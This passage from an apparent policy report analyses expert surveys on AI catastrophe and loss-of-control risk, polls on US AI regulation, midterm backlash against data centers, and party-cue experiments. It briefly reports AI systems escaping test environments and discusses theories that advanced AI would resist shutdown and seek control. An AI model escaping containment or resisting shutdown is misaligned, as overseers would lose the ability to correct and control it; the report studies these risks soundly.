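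Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments added no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that both made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

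Without new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows the average probabilities for five of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
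|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 17% | 7% |
| AI acting against human goals | 17% | 9% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

These numbers depend heavily on a broad definition of catastrophe. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and an event counted as a catastrophe if it reached the top level in any one of them. More than a million deaths would count, but so would $100 billion in financial losses, a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. Hurricane Katrina did roughly $125 billion of damage in 2005, so it would count by the financial standard, although it killed fewer than 2,000 people. The researchers first set the financial bar at $10 billion, but raised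 it when pilot tests showed that some risks already did more damage than that each year. They concede that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. In forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, because many of them overlap and one event might set off several others. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but the experts never estimated this combined probability.

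The main bias comes from recruitment, because people who choose to work on AI risk have usually decided that it matters. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to suggest colleagues, used their professional networks and let experts nominate themselves. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Only nine worked for frontier AI companies. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

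The experts still disagreed about probability after three rounds of discussion. The averages hide sharp differences over how much weight to give catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record. An average of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which a fifth are nearly certain of disaster and the rest dismiss it. A legislator might reasonably respond differently to these two panels.

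National security practitioners are similarly divided. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026 on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals, and 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends.

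The same people were much less worried about mass death. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many apparently imagine a loss of control that falls well short of disaster. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against superintelligence, and the respondents may have been more interested in AI risk than their colleagues. On the other hand, several incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments became known only after the survey closed. Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that these incidents would surely have influenced the results.

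### How 3% and 10% can both be true

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. This looks like a rebuttal of the Delphi study, and the UCL team presents it as a corrective to the attention that extreme scenarios receive.

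But someone can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and is certain that AI is already spreading false news. If asked to name one worry, she may well choose false news. She would then be among the 97% in the UCL survey and also contribute to a 10% average in the Delphi study.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts in the Delphi study to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Even this panel of risk specialists had no dominant concern. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%, compared with the 12.5% that each of the 24 risks would have received if the experts had chosen at random. Only 22% chose dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe.

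The 3% figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and coding thousands of responses by hand, and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgment. There were separate categories for worries about controlling AI or aligning it with human values (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding these to existential risk gives about 12%, slightly more than malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could go into several categories. A fair regrouping would also combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which appeared in nearly 25% of the answers. So existential risk is not most researchers' chief worry under any reasonable sorting, but 3% is a low estimate of the share who put loss of control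 over AI first.

The difference in questions explains only part of the gap. The Delphi panel consisted of risk specialists, while the UCL survey went to anyone who had written an AI paper, and the two were more than a year apart. The Delphi study also counted catastrophes that didn't threaten human existence. The best evidence that the question matters comes from the older AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were more like UCL's than the Delphi panel was. When asked for a probability, many of them gave 10% or more to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, which fits the optimism UCL found.

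Both sides in a political debate can therefore cite a survey accurately and still mislead people. A senator might say that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe without explaining how the survey defined catastrophe. Another might say that only 3% of researchers worry about extinction, when 3% is the share who worry about it more than any other risk. Neither survey shows how typical AI researchers would rate the chance of a catastrophe today.

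### Why experts disagree

Field found that experts' beliefs about AI tend to fall into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk. People in the second see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent, and expect advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control. The first group generally wants AI that outperforms humans to be built sooner than the second group does.

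Field suspects that some of the skeptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risk. Another safety concept concerns methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% thought it would always be possible to turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

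This is weaker evidence than it may appear. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim of overstatement was only 0.23 in size, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field's own experiment somewhat supports this reading. He randomly assigned respondents to one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear difference in how much they changed their minds. A short text is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings might have had more effect.

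An expert's job predicts their views at least as well. Asked whether they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risk, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship program, so their average is weak evidence about the wider field. Still, the differences suggest that an official who wants a particular answer could get it by choosing which experts to consult.

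Some of the disagreement was about forecasts made before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists, and 42% thought such AI was too far off to be worth worrying about. Faster progress might bring experts' forecasts closer together without settling whether an AI that can do science would also resist being switched off.

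### What experts want done

Experts agree more about modest remedies than their differing estimates of risk would suggest. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists to assess 27 measures. The three rated highest were incident reports combined with sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts thought these measures would be effective in every area of risk surveyed. In an earlier survey by Schuett and colleagues, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should accept outside audits and assess risks before release. Both teams deliberately chose people who work on AI governance or related risks, and Schuett's team asked what companies should do, not what the law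 should require.

Liccardo also identified these measures as common ground between developers and safety advocates, and California's expert working group recommended a similar set. If Congress requires them, it will be hard to tell whether lawmakers were following the experts or the developers who preferred audits to something stricter.

The Delphi experts also agreed about who should act. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and for many risks at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of UCL's respondents, a much broader group, agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards work. They left "pragmatic" efforts undefined, so experts may have imagined different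 laws. The drop from 22% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore shows that experts think something useful could be done, but it does not support audits or any other particular measure.

Experts agree more on the need for AI regulation than on the form it should take. Of the 42 respondents whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about cybersecurity, 93% wanted some regulatory standard for AI. But 36% preferred a federal baseline with additional rules for each industry, 31% wanted only industry rules, and 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements for every industry. Across the whole survey, about three-quarters of respondents rated model testing as effective against catastrophic risk, while international coordination ranked last among the options.

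Experts are more divided over whether to slow AI down. Field asked when people should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with choices ranging from never to as fast as possible, and found little consensus within or between professions. Of the national security practitioners, 38% wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. Researchers have done much less to test expert support for licensing or for a pause with specified terms, the kinds of measures that would cost developers most.

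Part of this division is over values, which better forecasts would not resolve. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5% has a strong reason to want a pause if they would accept only 1%, but no reason if they would accept 10%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents said less than 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to give a figure. Only half the sample, 56 people, gave usable answers on both the risk and their limit, and 61% of them put the risk at or above that limit.

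Experts on international affairs doubt that governments will settle such questions in time. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. This fits Haas's view that officials turn to experts after a crisis. But CFR asked for predictions about the world in 2035, and Brandt and Segal's summary doesn't explain how CFR chose the respondents. The respondents also know more about governments than about AI, so their pessimism is informative about politics but adds little to the evidence on technical risk.

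### Perplexity as a yardstick

Open letters can suggest more agreement than surveys find. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI development might accelerate beyond human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools, which don't yet exist, for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatures are significant because the signers' employers might lose money from a slowdown. But a letter shows only who agreed, not how many of their colleagues read it and declined.

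One such tool would be a common test of how capable a model is, so that developers who agree to stop at some level of ability can tell when a model has reached it. Perplexity, a score researchers have long used to compare language models, shows how hard such a test is to design.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

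perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ].

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number, takes little computation, and has tended to fall as developers trained larger models on more data.

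A model's perplexity score depends on which passages it is tested on and how it divides them into tokens, so two companies' scores may not be comparable. Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity might therefore restrict the part of training that is easiest to measure without limiting dangerous abilities.

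A measure could also favor whichever company relies more on the kind of training it overlooks, so people who agree that AI development needs a limit may still disagree about how to measure it. Legislators can't avoid this problem by choosing a different measure. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses training computation, which is also only loosely related to what a model can do. A rough proxy is tolerable for a disclosure law, because a developer covered by mistake only has to file some unnecessary reports. If the measure determined whether a company could build its next model, each error would do far more harm, and every developer would have a reason to look for ways to stay under the limit without making its models less dangerous.

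## What voters in each party want

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens from February and March 2026. About 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. "Too little" was the most common answer among Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%). The Republican majority is uncertain, because the margin of error is 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party. But few people in any party seem to want less regulation. Even among respondents who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% said the government had done too little.

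The center also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better, a gap of 65 points. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI regulation, 24% of people thought the two would have done about the same, the highest share for any of the eight issues.

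A 65-point gap is large, though small by the standards of American politics, and it far exceeds the 24-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who said the government had done too little. Voters in the two parties agree far more about wanting rules than about whom they trust to write them. The 24-point gap may itself overstate the disagreement over policy, since some Democrats may have said "too little" partly because they disapproved of a Republican president.

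### How much depends on the wording

Respondents can easily say that the government should do more, so some pollsters have tried to make the question harder by pairing regulation with an alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports one such survey, of 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels in June 2026. The institute promotes AI safety policy, so it has an interest in the result. The table shows answers to five of the survey's questions.

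| Question | For oversight | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% | 18% |

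The 78% figure is partly due to a weak alternative. The institute described the standards as preventing the use of AI to make bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the other option had no safeguards and made users responsible for any illegal activity. Support was 13 points lower when the alternative was voluntary review, which is closer to what the industry's allies propose. Oversight still won every comparison by at least five to two, and the institute published its full questions. But a sponsor who wanted a more impressive headline could gain almost 20 points by choosing which question to report.

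Polls also find more support when they leave out a "not sure" option. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports a June survey of 1,690 adults that Verasight sponsored itself. About 89% supported making companies disclose safety-test results, and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The results have no category for the undecided, so respondents apparently had to support or oppose these measures. When Verasight asked whether the government or the AI company should have the final say in a safety dispute, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the company, and 35% said they were not sure. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Many people in the 89% majorities probably have no firm opinion, and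 an opposing campaign might change their minds.

Such a campaign would most likely argue that strict rules would help China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. Republicans were less favorable than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, majorities in every party preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. Republican support may have softened since then, but the new wording could also explain the difference, because losing to China is worse than becoming less competitive.

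The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation, and the parties were within two points of each other on a formal safety review before release. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI (72% to 61%) and national-security testing (65% to 56%), while Democrats were more likely to favor government-led standards (67% to 61%). This pattern is roughly consistent with issue ownership, since each party's voters are more supportive of AI rules that resemble their party's existing positions. It suggests that a bill's sponsors could win over some Republican voters by describing safety tests as security tests.

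### An experiment without a sponsor's slogan

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary separately and at random. This let them estimate how much each feature mattered. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, in December 2025. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

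Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the effect of either other feature. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which shrinks the measured gap. A rough calculation that removes those pairs implies that respondents chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time when a pair offered both. That is a clear preference, but a much smaller one than 78% to 8%. The true preference may be somewhat stronger, because the main analysis included people who had failed an attention check and may have been choosing almost at random.

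The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Americans also preferred government rules to company rules, but had no clear preference between national and international ones. Ideology made no difference to support for government regulation, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected left-leaning people to favor it more than right-leaning people. How risky people thought AI was mattered much more.

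If the same is true within the United States, the gap Annenberg found between the parties probably comes more from party loyalty than from beliefs about government. But Lundgren and Tallberg combined all seven countries for this test and measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and government responsibility, so their result could miss a division specific to Democrats and Republicans. They also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules for severe accidents at a frontier developer.

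### Preemption

The AI Policy Institute calls preemption the least popular proposal it tested, because only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Another 50% of voters would accept state rules as a stopgap before a federal law, and 20% would leave the states free to regulate AI permanently.

The institute adds the last two groups together and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding the 50% to the 16% is equally accurate, and shows that two-thirds would accept an end to state regulation once Congress acts. The two sums support opposite sides in the dispute over the FRONTIER Act. The poll is strong evidence that voters oppose preempting state laws with nothing in their place, but it doesn't show that they would object to the July bill, which offered federal rules in exchange. It also doesn't show much demand for Trahan's floor, since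 the question didn't offer one.

### Why Republican support for AI passed Democratic support

People can want rules for AI and still want companies to keep developing it. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024; latest version June 2026) tracks the second attitude. Since April 2024, Jones has asked 11 new American adults every day how strongly they agree that they support further development of AI. Average support, on a scale from −3 to +3, fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30 days of the two-year series. It seems to have risen slightly until about April 2025, then declined. Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024 and have remained so.

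Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government. The timing is consistent with this, since Trump had won the election a month earlier and Republicans knew they were about to take power. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports a POLITICO poll in which views of data centers changed when the question linked the projects to Trump. That result is also consistent with Jones's idea, but people may just be following a leader they like, whether or not the leader is in office.

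Jones also suggests that growing commercial use of AI may have appealed to Republicans, and that Elon Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats. Commercial use was spreading both before and after the election, so it doesn't explain why the lines crossed when they did. Musk's campaigning for Trump fits the timing better, but Jones describes a rise in Republican support, and Democrats' dislike of Musk could explain only a fall in Democratic support. Some people who liked AI may also have started calling themselves Republicans around the election. Because Jones surveys new people each day, it isn't possible to distinguish them in the series from Republicans who changed their minds about AI.

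The sample is another reason for caution. It includes about 330 people a month (eleven a day), divided among both parties and independents, all users of a website that pays people to take part in research. Only about 5% were 65 or older. Jones finds that older people have recently been more supportive of AI than younger people, but in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. The questions differ, but older people who do paid online surveys are also probably more comfortable with technology than others their age.

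One change of government can't settle which explanation is right. If support follows power, Democrats should become more favorable to AI when their party next wins the White House, and Republicans less favorable. In that case, Democrats' higher demand for regulation may also be partly temporary and weaken under a Democratic president. The Democratic takeover of Congress in January 2027 will be a weaker test of this, since Trump will still be president, but Jones plans to keep collecting data until at least June 2027.

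### What the exit polls can show

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC News's November 2026 exit poll, 23% of voters said data centers were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Some 76% would oppose a new data center in their community. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the combined 56% as referring to AI and data centers together. If the question was worded that way, the result does not distinguish voters angry about their electricity bills from voters afraid of superintelligence.

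CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. The two networks have long shared an exit poll, so this may not be independent confirmation.

Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a Newsweek event that AI came last in its poll among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This result can be consistent with NBC's 56%, because voters can call several issues major and still decide on only one, such as prices. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies.

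Neither number shows how many votes AI changed. Measuring that would require knowing how people would have voted if AI had not been an issue, and exit pollsters interview them only after they have voted. Some voters probably picked a party for other reasons and then agreed with its position on data centers. According to CBS News, most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still mainly voted Republican.

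The best evidence that opposition to data centers affected voting comes from Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers who questioned 1,000 adults in August. Among opponents of data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers took partisanship, ideology and demographics into account, so the result is less likely to merely reflect the large number of Democrats among the opponents. But the survey measured opposition and voting plans at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Trump was promoting data centers and many Democrats were campaigning against them, so voters who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centers as well.

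The candidates' records are also weak evidence. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, and Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Texans may not have believed Abbott's late change of position, or it may have made no difference in a bad year for Republicans. A survey that interviewed the same voters before and after data centers became a campaign issue would be better evidence.

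### Data centers, jobs and children

Voters opposed data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, Mills reports. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the same event that there was little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions. Opposition to data centers therefore crosses party lines, and some places have restricted them by law.

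But opposition to data centers mostly isn't about catastrophic risk. When researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Jones also found that when people wrote about AI in general, the odds that they mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold per year. These concerns call for different policies than frontier AI safety does, since a town's ban on data centers doesn't make developers publish safety plans and a national audit requirement wouldn't lower anyone's electricity bill.

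Some evidence suggests that the two concerns are connected. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the second option included safety, security and transparency rules for the AI systems, 38% chose the ban. These rules did not address noise or water, so some opposition to data centers may come from opposition to unregulated AI. The second option also included job protections such as retraining, which may explain part of the drop.

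Job loss is a separate concern from AI safety. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing work to AI. The share was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans, a larger gap than on most safety questions. The usual proposals are retraining and rules about layoffs, neither of which would reduce the risk of a severe accident. Laws to protect children from harmful chatbots are also a separate matter, and the July FRONTIER Act treats them that way. A legislator could satisfy many worried voters by acting on child safety and electricity prices without regulating frontier developers.

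Voters endorse action on catastrophic risk when pollsters raise it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. But people rarely mention this risk unprompted when they explain their views on data centers, and agreeing with a statement is easier than basing a vote on it. By Culpepper's reasoning, the industry should find audit requirements easier to influence than decisions about data centers.

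### Whether AI matters more, and whom voters trust on it

At least some of the apparently rapid rise in opposition to data centers in 2026 comes from differences in poll questions. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* compares 49% opposition in the Annenberg survey early in the year with 61% in the summer, and NBC's exit poll found 76%. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which 30% chose. Of those who took a side, 70% were already opposed, so the real change by November may have been quite small.

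Voters can also oppose something without making it a priority. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, Free Press Journal reports. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue. This expectation is as much a prediction about other people as a reflection of their own priorities, but it gives politicians a reason to take positions early.

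Neither party had an established advantage on data centers before the 2026 midterms. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) noted in August that candidates in both parties were increasingly running ads against data centers. Democrats may have gained an advantage by November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that they led by 21 points on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, which released the poll, campaigns on climate and had called data centers a huge opportunity for candidates, so the figure should be discounted somewhat. Even at face value, the lead is about half the one Democrats held on the environment among independents in the 2002 poll that Egan reproduced.

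The lead also concerns data centers, not AI safety. Environmental damage and household costs are natural subjects for Democrats. They could become the party that voters trust on AI mainly because of data centers' use of water and electricity, without being especially trusted on the risks that frontier safety laws address.

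## Experiments on party cues and expert information

Polls can show that Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI, but not whether a party leader or an expert caused the disagreement. Suppose a poll finds that Trump's admirers share his view of state AI laws. They may have adopted the view from him, or they may admire him partly because he holds views like theirs. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different messages. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average except for the message, so a clear difference in their later opinions is probably due to the message. The method sacrifices some realism, because participants usually read one message closely and answer minutes later, whereas voters hear many competing messages over months without paying full attention.

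### When a politician takes a position on AI

A direct test of party cues would show everyone the same AI bill and vary only which party supports it. Few published experiments do this. The closest is *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026), which surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that had publicly warned against preemption. It asked each person about either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, chosen at random, and randomly assigned that candidate one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. People then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

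Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, even among Trump voters. In the states where he did worst, Republican voters favored Republican candidates who supported preemption, which is hard to reconcile with Toscano and Stone's conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes. Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way only after noticing that Republicans in the states they had focused on answered differently from Republicans elsewhere, so the pattern needs a new test. They also advise some skepticism about what people say would shift their votes.

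This experiment measured how a position on AI affects support for a candidate, whereas a party cue experiment measures how a politician's position affects voters' opinions. Toscano and Stone also asked people to react to statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and three technology figures, but removed the names to avoid bias. About 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI is against the working man. If they had shown his name to a random half of the sample, the difference in agreement between the halves would have measured his influence.

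Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether statements from a fictitious politician with no party label change opinions about AI. In the weeks before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs, or no statement. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced statement raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

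The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic one increased concern about job losses mainly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology. They questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

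Battiston and colleagues also offered people three real petitions. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign anything, and the pessimistic statement had no clear effect. They think this helps explain why politicians had avoided the subject. That explanation fits less well now, since candidates in both parties were campaigning against data centers by the summer of 2026. It may still hold for forecasts about jobs, which are more remote than a construction site nearby. The experiment also didn't show anyone the two parties disagreeing, and in Carmines and Stimson's theory voters have to notice such a disagreement before an issue divides them.

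### Indirect evidence from other issues

Evidence on real party leaders comes from other topics. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), used the fact that Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same policies. They told some people that he supported the liberal position and others the conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow him in either direction. So were self-described conservatives, who might have been expected to resist the liberal positions.

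Trump has also taken more than one side on AI regulation, challenging state AI laws but signing the accord on safety audits. If Barber and Pope's result carries over, many Republican voters would accept a federal audit law that he endorsed. Some Democrats might like the law less because of his endorsement.

The Covid-19 pandemic offers a closer parallel, because it was a new and technical problem on which the parties' voters at first mostly agreed. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 survey respondents between 2020 and 2022. Some tested endorsements of a vaccine by politicians, celebrities or Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert. Others told people what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended, or gave them facts about the virus and the vaccines. The table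 shows some of the effects, in percentage points. The first four rows show effects on people's intention to get vaccinated, and the last two show effects on their support for a rule on masks.

| Message | Date | Average effect | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine | October 2020 | −9.2 | Negative among Democrats, positive among strong Republicans |
| Fauci endorses a vaccine | October 2020 | +5.5 | None found |
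| Biden endorses the vaccine | Spring 2021 | −9.7 | No clear difference |
| Obama endorses the vaccine | Spring 2021 | −10.9 | No clear difference |
| CDC recommends masks only for the unvaccinated | June 2021 | +6.0 | None found |
| CDC recommends masks for everyone | September 2021 | +1.5 | None found |

Trump's endorsement divided the parties and had a negative effect on average, but both effects disappeared when the question also named Fauci. Endorsements by Biden and Obama backfired even among Democrats. By the spring of 2021, however, the experiment included only unvaccinated people, and a Democrat who was still unvaccinated was probably not a typical follower of either man. Fauci's endorsement had also stopped helping by then. Trump had begun attacking Fauci, which may have reduced Republicans' trust in him, but the change in who took part could also explain the result.

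Facts and official guidance either affected supporters of both parties by similar amounts or had little effect on anyone. The evidence for this is stronger for the mask guidance than for the facts. In the guidance experiments, Baxter-King and colleagues could rule out a difference in effect between the parties of more than five points, but in two of the five experiments on facts they could not rule out a difference of ten. They also had to design the experiments too quickly to register their analyses in advance.

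Other studies of endorsements found different results. Pepinsky (2020), in *Partisan Endorsement Experiments Do Not Affect Mass Opinion on COVID-19*, reports that partisan endorsements and messages from Trump had no significant effect in March 2020, perhaps because people were already hearing about little else. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, an experiment with 1,480 Republicans, found that unvaccinated participants reported 5.7% higher intentions to get vaccinated after seeing endorsements by prominent Republicans, including a video of Trump, than after seeing none. Silence is therefore not always the best choice for politicians, since a leader can persuade his own side, though he risks putting off the other.

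### Trust in an agency under the other party

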